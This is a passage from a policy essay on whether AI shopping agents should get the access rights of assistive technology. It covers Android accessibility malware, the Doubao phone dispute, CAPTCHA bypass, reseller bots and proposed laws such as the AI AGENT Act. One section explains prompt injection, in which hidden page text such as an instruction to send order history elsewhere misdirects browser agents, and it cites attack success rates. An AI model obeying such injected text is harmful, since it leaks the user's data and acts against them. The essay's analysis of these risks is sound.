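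On October 26, the group published interim comments instead of a decision. It recognized that WebMCP could make agents faster and less prone to error, but feared a "web for agents" in which people could no longer use some sites through ordinary controls. Some members wanted the authors to finish the declarative version, which stays tied to a visible form, before releasing the imperative one. The group also plans to publish separate advice on how agents use the web in general, covering security, privacy and how users delegate their identity.

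The review was still open in late November. The W3C TAG had agreed to wait for a revised position from Mozilla, which was working with Google on changes to the proposal. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) explains that WebMCP is only a community group's draft, so it is not yet on the path to becoming a W3C standard.

The work may soon move to a new Agentic Web Working Group. Flanagan reports that its proposed charter names two of the W3C's accessibility groups as partners, including the one responsible for ARIA. That would give accessibility specialists a say while the design can still change, though coordination would not give them a veto. In *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (2026), Le Hegaret, the W3C's head of technical strategy, also suggests writing requirements for agents together with requirements for users.

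### Whether agents make pages better for disabled people

The Safari team hopes that companies will fix their pages for agents and that disabled people will benefit. So far, there is no sign of this in WebAIM's yearly survey of a million home pages. *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* (Gullo, 2026) reports that the share with accessibility failures that software can detect was 95.9 percent in 2024, 94.8 percent in 2025 and 95.9 percent in 2026. On these figures, 2026 undid one year of progress, although Gullo writes that it wiped out six.

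The survey is a weak test of the hope. It counts a page as a failure whether the page has one fault or a hundred, so the total could stay the same even if many pages improved. The 2026 results also came out months before Muse, when few shops were losing sales because an agent could not find a button. Gullo blames the setback on developers who publish AI-written pages without checking them, a plausible cause that has little to do with agents visiting pages.

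The differences between what agents and people need are better reasons for doubt. *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People* (Zong and Elavsky, 2026) discusses llms.txt, a format in which sites offer AI models their content as plain text. A model can take in a long document at once, but a blind reader needs headings to find the right part. In WebAIM's 2019 survey, 68.8 percent of screen reader users said they would move through the headings first to find something on a long page. A model that can interpret a photo of a shoe also does not need a written description of it, so a shop that designs its site only for agents has no reason to write one.

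Adrian Roselli's warning that companies would fill ARIA labels with text for machines also seems to be coming true. Atkinson told the TAG in June that people were already putting text meant for agents into ARIA attributes, but gave no numbers, so the practice may still be rare.

Shops still have a reason to add missing labels, because AudioEye's test suggests that bad pages can lose them orders from agents. That reason would disappear if agents could order through WebMCP tools that bypass the page.

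## How the protection could be abused

The fourth premise of the analogy is that agents cause no extra harm large enough to justify treating them differently from assistive technology. People have already exploited rights created for disabled people, through relay fraud and fake service animals. Software adds to the problem because malware can request the same permissions as a screen reader, and one person can run hundreds of copies of an agent. The abuse often harms disabled people, since sites respond by making the accessible route harder to use.

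### Malware that poses as an aid

A screen reader on an Android phone has to read what other apps display and press their buttons. Android normally prevents apps from doing this, so it has an accessibility permission that the user can turn on for a particular app. That app can then read the text on the screen, including messages and bank balances, and tap and type as the user would.

Thieves also want the access that assistive technology has. Typically, the victim installs an app that looks like a parcel tracker. The app requests the accessibility permission under a pretext, then monitors the victim logging in to a bank. XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* describes malicious apps that used the permission to record what people typed or to trick them with fake screens. Singapore's police counted 1,899 malware scams in 2023, with losses of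 at least S$34.1 million, or about S$18,000 per case, though some of these may not have involved the permission.

Banks have responded by warning customers about the permission itself. Standard Chartered tells customers in Hong Kong to turn it off for any downloaded app "with potential risks". That is good advice for a fake parcel tracker, but someone who operates their phone through a downloaded switch-control app could follow it too cautiously and lose the use of the phone.

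Google first tried to restrict the permission in 2017 but backed down after protests from developers whose apps made legitimate use of it. Since January 28, 2026, the rules for Google Play, Android's main app store, have barred ordinary apps from using the permission to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute" actions. Google (2025) justified the ban by saying that such apps can change settings without the user's permission and act without the user's knowledge. An app may still follow a fixed script that a person wrote.

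Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* exempts verified accessibility tools if their autonomous functions serve the core purpose of helping disabled people. The developer must declare which disabilities the app serves and who its users are, and send a video of it in use. A voice assistant for the general public does not qualify, even if it sometimes helps people who cannot use their hands.

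This test, much like the one in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, depends on whom a product is for. A phone version of OLLA, the research program for blind users, would have a good chance of qualifying, but Muse would not, even on a blind shopper's phone. The test makes sense as a defense against malware, because Google can examine an app before releasing it but cannot know who will install it. However, it shuts out disabled people who rely on mainstream agents, and it does little to restrict phone makers, who can give an assistant other powers.

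### The dispute over the Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, makes an AI assistant called Doubao. In December 2025, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone on which Doubao could operate other companies' apps. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) explains that Doubao did not need the accessibility permission. ZTE had given it a system-level permission, INJECT_EVENTS, which let it make taps that apps could not distinguish from a person's. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that phone makers usually reserve this permission for their own system components.

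Within days, the phone ran into blocks at the messaging app WeChat, the payment app Alipay, the shopping app Taobao and several banks. WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security controls. On December 6, ByteDance stopped Doubao from operating financial apps.

Users also had reasons to worry, because assistants from established companies exposed them in some of the same ways as malware. In a video that spread widely in China, a Doubao user found their bank balance visible on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao. Sacks also describes a Chinese study of six phones whose AI assistants did use the accessibility permission. The assistants could see bank card passwords and chat logs without notifying the user. Some phones turned the permission off after each task, while others left it on after the assistant hailed a taxi.

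The China Software Industry Association has published two voluntary standards that conflict on whose consent an agent needs. Its *移动互联网服务可访问性安全要求* (2025), issued in April, requires an agent to have permission from both the app and the user, a rule known as dual authorization. It also requires operating systems to reserve the accessibility permission for disabled people and others who need special help. Under its *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), issued that October, apps should not demand any authorization beyond the user's.

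In one case since then, the Guangzhou Internet Court sided with the apps, granting an injunction on April 30, 2026. *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口* (杨, 2026) calls this the first unfair-competition case about an AI agent and reads the order as judicial recognition of dual authorization. The coverage does not name the parties, so nothing connects the order to Doubao. An opinion article, *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (第一财经, 2026), argues that courts developed dual authorization for particular disputes and that it has no general basis in Chinese statutes. Work on a mandatory national standard had begun by September.

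When ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant that month, it tried to settle the matter with its own protocol, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). Developers can use it to block Doubao from a whole app, a page or a kind of action. 央视新闻's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, compares SAEP to robots.txt. For the first 30 days, Doubao operated in other companies' apps only if they opted in. After that, it could operate in them unless they opted out. 闫's *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (2026) reports that early buyers of the M153 could no longer order taxis and meals through Doubao, and that some complained they had got out of the habit of ordering by hand.

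中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) counted 155 apps that had refused by the end of the 30 days. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and its affiliates accounted for 66 of them, and Alibaba's group for 23. Several banks and the AI companies DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. People can still use all these apps by hand. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026), which counted 151, notes that the list gives no reasons.

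Apps probably had different reasons for refusing Doubao's phone assistant. 吕 (2026) points out in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* that a bank has to prevent fraud and a competitive game has to prevent cheating. DeepSeek and Kimi, meanwhile, compete with Doubao. 宁 (2026) reports in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* that two lawyers at a Fudan University seminar argued that platforms block agents mainly for commercial reasons but cite security in public.

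App companies seem to object less to agents as such than to losing control over what agents can do. The assistant on StepFun's STEPX Neo, a rival to the Doubao phone, never reads the screen or imitates taps, and uses only functions that apps have opened to it. 定焦One's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) reports that nearly 100 companies agreed to work with it, including Alipay and Meituan, which had both refused Doubao. But Meituan opened only its errand service and not food delivery, its best-known business. Companies can use this control to protect customers from fraud, and also to protect their own advertising.

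Nobody has reported an exception in SAEP for disabled users. If a blind owner of the phone finds that their screen reader fails in Taobao, they therefore cannot have Doubao finish the purchase, even though the April 2025 standard would allow their aid the accessibility permission.

### Audio tests and what replaced them

Accessible routes into websites also attract bots. Many picture-based human-verification tests let blind people transcribe a recording instead. As speech recognition improved, software could do this too. In 2017, University of Maryland researchers tested a program on 450 audio challenges from Google's reCAPTCHA, and it passed 85 percent. Google switched from spoken digits to phrases, but the researchers' next version passed about 90 percent.

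Blind people did much worse on earlier audio tests. In 2009, Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender tried several on blind participants, who got only 43 percent right on the first attempt. The recordings were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest how poorly such a test can distinguish people from software.

The defenses have made matters worse for some of these users. Google's service can block the recording if it detects possible automated traffic from the visitor's network, which leaves a blind visitor with only the pictures. hCaptcha relies on its accessibility cookie instead. Registering for the cookie is burdensome, and the National Federation of the Blind complains that it often fails silently, so users cannot tell whether it is active. The Federation also opposes bringing back audio challenges, because deafblind people cannot use them.

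Phone support can have the same problem. According to the American Council of the Blind's *2026 Resolutions* (2026), Amazon sometimes requires callers to its Disability Access Line to open a link in a text message and find a button on a web page. Many blind customers find this difficult or impossible, especially on the phone they are using for the call. The Council wants Amazon to offer alternatives such as one-time codes, which it says would not weaken security.

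An exemption for disabled people's agents could be abused in the same way. If agents with an "accessible" label could skip a site's checks, bots would adopt the label, and the site would then add registration and expiry dates that burden genuine users. But keeping the ordinary tests would not help much. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that their program could solve all of reCAPTCHA's picture challenges. Sites would do better to drop puzzles for everyone and limit what each visitor can do.

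### One reseller with 500 sessions

Suppose a shop puts 1,000 pairs of shoes on sale at three in the morning, with a limit of two pairs per order. A purchase requires ten page views, which take a person five minutes and an agent one minute.

The overnight shopper's agent opens ten pages and buys one pair, which the shop would hardly notice. The reseller's 500 agents open 5,000 pages in the first minute, the same number that 2,500 people would open in that time. They place 500 orders for two pairs each and take the entire stock four minutes before anyone shopping by hand can finish. The table shows how many pairs the reseller would get under various rules.

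| Rule | Reseller's pairs, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Two pairs per order, with no limit on orders | 1,000 |
| The same, but a real person must direct every session | 1,000 |
| The same, but that person must be disabled, and the reseller has a disabled partner | 1,000 |
| Two pairs per customer, judged by payment card and delivery address | 2 |
| Two pairs per customer, but the reseller borrows 50 people's accounts | 100 |
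| A draw for 500 lots of two pairs among 5,000 accounts, 50 of them borrowed | About 10 |

Checking who the user is does not prevent this abuse, just as it would not have stopped the hired guides at Disney. A limit per customer works far better, without requiring anyone to reveal a disability. The shop still needs to know when two sessions belong to the same customer, but it can usually tell from the card and address.

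Ticket sellers have long dealt with bulk buying, and purchase limits have not always stopped it. New York's attorney general found that one broker's bot bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert within a minute in December 2014, although the seller advertised a limit of four. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused a Maryland broker of using 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert. The limit was six, so the broker could have stayed within it on every account.

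The BOTS Act, a US law passed in 2016, makes it illegal to get around the controls that enforce ticket limits. It does not ban automated buying as such, so a person whose agent buys two tickets within the rules does not violate it.

The draw in the last row works better against borrowed accounts because speed gives no advantage. It would also help blind shoppers who don't use an agent, since they generally need more time than sighted people. Few shops would want to run a draw for ordinary stock, but they don't need to, because resellers have little interest in shoes that anyone can buy the next day.

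Some of the strongest supporters of agents accept such limits. The article in 第一财经 argues that the user's consent should be enough for an agent to enter an app, but concedes that platforms are right to worry about mass automation beyond what users have authorized.

### Claims made on behalf of disabled people

The same article says dual authorization would harm disabled people who struggle with complicated screens, as well as office workers buying tickets. That is a fair point, but agent makers would gain far more from a general right of access than from one limited to disabled people. They could use sympathy for disabled users to win a right that would mostly serve other people.

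The way a company treats its own disabled customers helps show how seriously to take such claims. Meta defends Muse in the name of its customers, but in November 2024 it closed m.facebook.com, a simple version of Facebook that many blind people preferred because it worked well with screen readers. The Federation complains that Meta cited security without giving specifics and that the alternatives it offers are inadequate. This does not make Meta wrong about Muse, but Meta has itself given a vague security reason for closing a site that blind people relied on.

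AI companies also owe something to earlier work on accessibility. Sacks quotes Zhu Yue, a legal scholar at Tongji University, who says that AI "enjoys a free lunch" when companies train it on images and their descriptions. People wrote many of those descriptions for blind readers.

Disabled people's objections to a block can be genuine. In 2023, when Reddit began charging outside apps for access to its data, blind users protested that they depended on some of those apps. Reddit exempted noncommercial apps designed for accessibility. These limits stopped commercial developers from claiming the exemption, but they did not help blind people who preferred a commercial app made for everyone. Lawmakers who write an exception for "accessible" agents would also have to choose between a narrow exception that leaves out products some disabled people prefer and a broad one that commercial developers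 could claim.

Site owners could also misuse the comparison by leaving a payment button unlabeled and telling blind customers to use an agent. No company is known to have made this defense in court. Taylor (2025), in *AI will be a Big Win for Blind Users*, argues that it would fail because the ADA covers barriers on the site whatever software the customer has, so a blind person with the most basic screen reader could sue just as well as one with the latest AI. Taylor works for UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, and is a little too confident, because Title III lets a business choose among aids that work, and a shop might argue that its own free agent is one. That argument would be hard to sustain if the agent were like the one in the OLLA study, which fully completed barely half of its commands.

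Companies have already oversold AI as a substitute for accessible pages. In 2025, the FTC ordered accessiBe to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website comply with WCAG. The National Federation of the Blind had condemned the company's conduct four years earlier.

Disability organizations have said a good deal about AI but very little about blocked agents. None of the 16 resolutions that the Federation passed in July 2026, or the two that the American Council of the Blind adopted that month, is about websites refusing agents. That may only be because Meta didn't release Muse until September. The Federation did demand that companies train their coding models to produce accessible code by default, and that blind people take part in designing and testing the tools.

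A more relevant draft, which the Council's convention referred to its board, covers human helpers at convention meals, such as interpreters for deafblind people. It would treat helper and attendee as "one unified person" for entry, but a helper who attends for personal reasons would pay separately. The draft does not mention AI. By analogy, though, it would protect Muse while it buys the shopper's shoes, but not while Meta collects data from the session for its own use.

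### Attacks on the agent's own user

The user can also be the victim of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page misdirect the agent. The agent receives the page's text in much the same form as its user's instructions, so the model may confuse the two.

Developers have become much better at preventing this. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. By November, the rate was about 1 percent, though in a different test and with a newer model. Later models may do better, but even a low rate can hurt many people, because an attacker can show the same text to every visitor. At 1 percent, a page that 100,000 agents visited would misdirect about 1,000 of them.

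A screen reader just reads the same hostile text aloud. A shopper who hears "send the order history to this address" in a description of running shoes will probably find it odd. Blind people may have an advantage, because screen readers generally speak white text on a white background, which a sighted person watching an agent would miss. They lose that advantage if they hear only the agent's summary.

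Security specialists warn of a "lethal trifecta" in agents, meaning access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. A conventional screen reader has the first two, but it does not follow instructions in the text it reads and does not need to send anything to its maker. The April 2025 Chinese standard lists risks for both agents and accessibility features. Most of the risks for accessibility features differ from those for agents, such as a screen reader speaking private information where others can hear it.

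| Risk | Conventional screen reader | User-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text on a page | The user hears it and decides | The model may obey it |
| Private data on the screen | People nearby may overhear it | The maker's servers often receive it |
| A mistake at checkout | The user may press the wrong button | The model may press it unnoticed |
| A break-in at the maker | Exposes little about what users read | May expose many users' sessions |

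Doubao shows how much data an agent may need. Sacks cites an industry expert who said that Doubao uploads an image of the screen at every step of tasks that require planning, but that ByteDance neither stores these images nor trains its models on them. Users have to take this largely on trust, and the images can include messages from friends who never agreed to the upload. Some Chinese specialists want phones to process chats and photos locally, which would reduce the risk but might require a smaller, less capable model.

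The usual safeguard for dangerous steps is to hand control back to the user. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, recommends this for payments and transfers. The October 2025 Chinese standard goes further and would keep agents away from payments, password changes, electronic signatures and door locks. It also calls for agents to ask for consent in forms that suit disabled people.

A shopper who is watching the agent can take over at the payment page in a few seconds, but an agent that stops there is no help to a blind shopper or a user too ill to supervise. A spending limit approved in advance would protect both of these users better than a ban on payments. If the bank or wallet enforced the limit instead of the model, it would hold even if a hostile page fooled the agent.

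## Possible rules, tested on the same cases

Limits on purchases and spending could prevent much of the abuse, but they don't explain why a shop should admit a sighted customer's agent at all. Whether it should depends on the second premise of the analogy, that sites should admit assistive technology because it carries out the user's own access, not only because the user is disabled.

### Equality and autonomy

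According to the equality argument, an aid deserves protection because it removes a disadvantage other people do not face. A sighted customer can see what a payment button is for, and a screen reader gives a blind customer the same information. The watching shopper can already use the checkout, so a shop that blocks the agent takes away a convenience but leaves the shopper no worse off than other customers.

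A shopping agent that is a convenience for one person can be a need for another. Watson suspects that people who see these agents as "a solution in need of a problem" have never depended on a keyboard or felt overwhelmed by the amount of information on a page. Many people who feel overwhelmed would not count as disabled in law, so the equality argument covers more people than disability law does, though not everyone.

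According to the autonomy argument, people may choose the tools they act through and do not have to justify the choice. The blog Educated Guesswork quotes a Mozilla statement of principles, under which people who browse with assistive technology "need not ask the site's permission". The same passage extends this freedom to people who change a page's colors, rearrange its content or block trackers. Mozilla treats assistive technology as one example of a freedom everyone has. The blog's writer, who worked on the statement while at Mozilla, thinks it covers AI agents too.

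Autonomy, unlike equality, could explain why sites tolerate screen readers regardless of who uses them, but tolerating them places no burden on the sites. The two arguments lead to different conclusions when a tool does impose a burden. A shop may have to pay for a ramp so that a customer in a wheelchair can get in, but few people think it must widen its door for a customer who would like to bring a large cart from home. The customer in the wheelchair cannot shop there without the ramp, whereas the customer with the cart has only a preference to weigh against the owner's.

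Disability law values autonomy. Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities lists "the freedom to make one's own choices" among its principles. But the law's purpose is to give disabled people the freedom that others already have, and it does not determine how much freedom people in general should have.

The second premise therefore seems partly true. Everyone has some claim to use their own tools, so a shop should have a reason for blocking the watching shopper's agent, though it should need a much better reason to block the blind shopper's.

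### The comparison with curb ramps

Advocates of a general right often point to curb cuts, the sidewalk ramps that cities built for wheelchair users and that also help people with strollers and suitcases. Opus Research's *Bots are People Too (Kind Of)* (2025) calls accessible web design a "digital curb cut" that helps both people and AI agents.

That is a good argument for labeling buttons but a weak one for admitting agents. A parent with a stroller doesn't make the ramp worse for the next wheelchair user, while a reseller's 500 agents can buy all of a shop's stock. Ramps have also caused conflicts between disabled people. Blind pedestrians had used the curb's edge to tell where the sidewalk ended, so cities had to add bumpy paving. Similarly, text that a developer adds to a button for agents may make it harder to use with a screen reader.

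However, nobody checks who uses a ramp. Someone who accepts only the equality argument could prefer a right for everyone, as the Reading Rights Coalition did in the Kindle dispute, so that disabled people do not have to prove that they are disabled.

### Site owners decide

Under the simplest rule, each site owner decides which agents to admit. US law is already close to this, apart from duties under disability law and the limits the Perplexity ruling placed on hacking claims.

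Publishers have explained why they want this control. The News/Media Alliance told the appeals court that its members earn most of their digital income from subscriptions and advertising, and that both depend on distinguishing people from software. Advertisers want to know whom they are reaching, and agents' visits distort counts of clicks and views. Publishers can also earn a commission when readers follow a link and buy something. They use registration to learn what readers like and to persuade them to subscribe. The Alliance cites the Spanish newspaper El Mundo, whose rate of turning readers into subscribers rose by 60.4 percent after it introduced registration.

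The El Mundo figure shows that registration is valuable, but not that agents threaten it, since a subscriber's agent would use the subscriber's registered account. The worry about advertising is better founded, because nobody sees the advertisements when an agent reads an article and gives its user a three-sentence summary. If agents identified themselves, the publisher could correct its counts but would still lose the income. A shop is in a better position because the agent's user may buy something.

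Server load is a weaker reason for blocking a single customer's agent. The Alliance complains that disguised bots use up bandwidth and slow sites down, and it cites a 300 percent rise in AI bot activity since 2025. That figure covers many kinds of bot, so it does not show how much of the load comes from customers' agents. A limit on requests would address the load more precisely than a ban.

Amazon's main public reason is security. A dishonest seller could hide instructions for agents in a product photo on Amazon's own site. Educated Guesswork notes that the maker of a browser agent would struggle to prevent this, because reading the page is the agent's job. But the blog adds that a serious flaw in any browser could do as much damage, and questions whether security alone explains the lawsuit. Amazon could reduce the danger itself by checking sellers' photos and descriptions. It has a stronger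 case for blocking an agent that repeatedly falls for such attacks, particularly if Amazon has to refund the victims.

Amazon also complains that Comet spoils its personalized shopping experience. According to Jones Day, Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising and upselling. Amazon sells prominent places in its search results, which an agent can ignore. Amazon's commercial interest is real, because a shop that loses advertising income may raise its prices or its fees to sellers, but customers have no duty to look at advertisements.

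The largest risk of letting site owners decide is that they will use that power against competitors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) told the court that companies had tried for decades to use anti-hacking law to shut down price-comparison tools. It cited an estimate that restrictions on airfare comparison cost US travelers $7.3 billion a year. The estimate is about comparison sites, so it can only suggest what a ban on shopping agents might cost. But an agent that cannot look at Amazon is much less useful for comparing prices.

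Site owners would not necessarily block everyone. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points to Shopify, which lets agents buy from its merchants, and to a standard from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe that lets merchants sell through agents. Wu also thinks a site's veto cannot last, because companies such as Amazon both receive other companies' agents and send out their own. This may be too optimistic, since large companies could admit one another's agents and still exclude a small developer that makes an agent for blind people but has nothing to offer in return.

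In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman predicts that site operators will "overclaim" any legal power to keep visitors out. Under each of the other three rules, operators would have to justify at least some refusals.

### An exception for disabled users

Under the second rule, sites could block agents in general but would have to admit agents acting for disabled users. The equality argument directly supports this rule, and the burden on sites would be modest because relatively few customers would qualify. The main difficulty would be deciding which users qualify.

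A site could take the user's word, as staff usually do with Segway riders. The user would tick a box and keep most of their privacy, but a reseller could tick the same box 500 times. The site could instead require a certificate. Bookshare, an online library for people with reading disabilities, already asks its US members for proof of disability, but they disclose it once, to an organization that exists to serve them. A customer with accounts at 40 shops might have to disclose it 40 times, mostly to companies with no experience of handling medical information. People without a diagnosis would not qualify, nor would someone who had broken a wrist and needed help for only six weeks.

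An outside organization could instead check the user once and issue anonymous tokens, as in Privacy Pass. But if only disabled people could get the tokens, a shop that received one from a logged-in customer would still learn that the customer was disabled. The issuer could hide this by giving the same tokens to other people with a right to use an agent. Including more people would better protect disabled users' privacy and bring the exception closer to a general right.

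An exception could also leave disabled people with worse agents. If most sites blocked Muse for everyone else, Meta would have less reason to keep it working on those sites, even though disabled users would still have the right to use it there.

### Equal treatment while a person is present

The third rule would protect any user-directed agent while a person is present. A shop could not refuse the agent or treat its user worse than other customers. The shop could still enforce limits that apply to all customers, cap the number of sessions and require the agent to identify itself. Since no site can tell whether someone is watching, "present" would in practice have to mean that the person approves the purchase.

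No legislature is known to have proposed exactly this, but Wu recommends something similar for cases under the CFAA. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's authorization, even when it runs in its maker's cloud. A site could overcome the presumption by showing that the maker had used a particular session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another project. Comet and Muse would therefore get the same treatment if they did the same task.

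Wu takes this test from the law on employers and employees. In an English case of 1834, *Joel v. Morison*, the judge said that an employer is responsible for a servant who makes a detour while on the master's business, but not for one who goes off on a "frolic of his own". Wu also cites a more recent Ninth Circuit decision about Rimini Street, a company that supported users of Oracle's software. Rimini used automated tools to download files for customers who had a right to them. Oracle's terms prohibited the tools, but the court held that using them did not violate California's anti-hacking law.

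A site may find it hard to show that an agent's maker went beyond the user's errand, because the site never sees the user's instruction. Wu replies that the site can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the rest of the evidence in a lawsuit. That might work for Amazon, but a small shop could not afford the lawsuit. Wu's presumption is also a defense only against hacking claims. Sites could still block the agent or close the customer's account, so lawmakers would have to add a duty to serve.

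Wu's test does not require anyone to be present, so it protects some agents that a presence requirement would leave out. The overnight shopper's agent, for example, is still on the shopper's errand at three in the morning. The test depends instead on whose purposes the agent is serving, which matters more to the site.

### Boulos and the case for a general right

The broadest rule would give everyone a right to act through software of their choice, whether or not they are present. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) argues for this right on grounds of liberty. Platforms already use AI to set prices and choose what people see, and Boulos thinks people need their own agents to counter this. Antitrust law offers little help because it deals with monopolies, whereas blocking agents is common across the industry.

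Boulos calls non-discrimination law "inert" here because platforms shut out everyone's agents alike. He thinks protecting only certain groups would be perverse, and the harm to those groups would be very hard to prove without access to the platforms' systems.

Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from the right he proposes. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AI agents are getting a lobby group in DC* that Imbue, Anthropic and Intuit belong to the Agentic Futures Initiative, an industry group that wants agents to work across platforms.

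Boulos's criticism of non-discrimination law is right about the watching shopper, who belongs to no protected group, but too sweeping for the blind shopper, who has a credible claim under the ADA while the payment button stays broken. The criticism also doesn't apply to every rule on discrimination. Boulos himself wants to stop platforms from discriminating "on the basis of the tools they use for access", and the third rule would do this for people who are present.

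His right would also cover more than shopping. One of his examples is Salesforce, which changed its terms to stop the search company Glean from using customers' data from Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. Whether one company may copy and index another company's messages is a very different question from whether a customer may buy shoes through an agent, and the comparison with assistive technology does little to support the broader claim.

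### The ACCESS Act and laws on social media

Boulos points to the ACCESS Act, a bill by Senator Mark Warner, as a step toward such a right. Warner introduced it in 2019 and reintroduced it in 2025 with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill would let people delegate their access to agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and bar those agents from using the data for their own commercial benefit. But it covers only large communications platforms, such as social networks, so it would not help someone buying shoes. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 7, 2025, according to Congress.wiki's *ACCESS Act of 2025* (2025), and no later action is known.

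State lawmakers have also focused on social media. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), which took effect on July 1, 2026, promotes open standards for moving a user's data between social media services. Its amended definitions take effect in July 2027. In California, the last known action on Assembly Bill 2169, which covers social media platforms and AI models, was its passage by a committee on April 21, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 2169* (2026).

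The EU's Digital Markets Act has bound the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, since March 2024. They must give users, and third parties that users authorize, continuous and free access to the users' data. A European shopper could rely on this to give an agent their order history, but it does not clearly entitle the agent to place the next order. Goodman (2026) notes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the Act's requirements to work with other companies' products have also been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple.

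### The AI AGENT Act

Warner's newer bill, the AI AGENT Act, is much closer to the dispute over Muse. He released a draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill on July 21. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) record shows it went to the Commerce Committee the same day. No vote on it is known as of early December.

The June draft would apply to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to Goodman. A small shoe shop could go on blocking agents, but Amazon could not do so freely. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes how the draft would work:

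1. The user authorizes an agent, and can withdraw the authorization at any time.
2. The agent's provider registers with the FTC, which can remove providers that break the rules.
3. The platform maintains an interface through which the agent can do what the user could do, but no more.
4. The platform may set reasonable limits on how often the agent makes requests. If the agent exceeds them, the platform may charge its provider or restrict its use.
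5. If the platform refuses an agent for privacy or security reasons, it has to explain why in a public report. The provider gets 14 days to fix the problem and can appeal to the FTC.

The agent would also have duties to its user. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense or ignore the user's instructions, and it would have to keep a record of its actions. A platform with its own agent would have to give rival agents equivalent access, so Amazon could not reserve its store for its own agent.

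Goodman compares the draft to the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which US regulators made the telephone monopoly let customers attach other companies' devices to its network. That history supports a general right for a reason Goodman does not mention. In the 1960s, deaf people who wanted to type over the phone had to rest the handset on a special coupler, partly because phone companies prohibited direct connections. Regulators later let people plug in any registered device that met technical standards, so deaf people benefited without needing a special exception.

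Unlike a phone attachment, though, an AI agent does not behave the same way every day. Goodman doubts that anyone can yet verify whether an agent has served its user faithfully. The draft's record of actions should be easy to produce, but it may not show why the agent chose one pair of shoes over another. Warner would let providers earn money from affiliate links as long as they put the user first. If an agent recommended the shoes that paid a commission, an inspector might not be able to tell bias from an honest mistake about the user's taste. Goodman also worries that the FTC has become less independent since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire its commissioners. An administration could use registration to pressure an agent's maker.

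Another difficulty is that the bill provides a separate interface for agents and does not address agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Amazon might therefore comply by building that interface while continuing to block Comet from its ordinary pages. If the interface offered less than those pages, people using agents would get an inferior version, like the text-only sites that blind people remember.

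Registration could also burden people who build their own tools. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) counts a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider. Under a literal reading, a blind programmer who wrote a small agent to press unlabeled buttons would have to register with the FTC before using it on Amazon. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting people who run one agent for one account.

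### Open banking

Open banking is the best-developed example of a right to act through accredited companies. Since 2018, banks in the EU and Britain have had to let licensed providers read a customer's payment account or start payments from it, if the customer agrees. The provider needs no contract with the bank, but it must carry insurance and identify itself with a digital certificate. The bank can refuse only if it has objective evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator.

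The rules also require the bank to refund the customer if money leaves the account without the customer's authorization, so the customer does not have to work out which company made the mistake. The bank can then recover the loss from the provider if the provider was at fault.

Under European open banking rules, banks may build a dedicated interface for third-party providers. If it fails, they generally have to let providers in through the pages that customers use, unless a regulator has exempted the bank. A similar rule for agents would stop a shop from using a broken agent interface as an excuse to block them.

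In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule in October 2024 that would require banks to share account data with companies their customers choose. Banks sued, and a year later a federal court barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it. JPMorgan has meanwhile negotiated fees with the main companies that collect this data. If other companies have no legal right to access, a bank can let them in and still set the price.

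The model would fit shops less well. A bank account has a few standard functions, such as showing a balance and making a payment, while shops differ in what they sell and how customers search, return goods and use coupons. Most shops could not afford to build and maintain a separate interface. Lawmakers could require Amazon to provide one and forbid smaller shops from blocking accredited agents from their ordinary pages. Accreditation would still cost money, so the rules would need a cheap way for research projects such as OLLA to get accredited, or blind people might lose the tools made specifically for them.

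### The five cases under each rule

The table shows whose agent a shop would have to admit, assuming that the shop is large enough for the fourth rule to apply, that the rule works like Warner's draft, and that the ADA remains in force throughout.

| User | Site owners decide | Exception for disabled users | Equal treatment while a person is present | General right, with registered agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
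| Blind shopper | No, apart from a possible ADA claim | Yes, with proof, but contested if the button works | Yes | Yes |
| Watching shopper | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overnight shopper | No | No | Contested | Yes |
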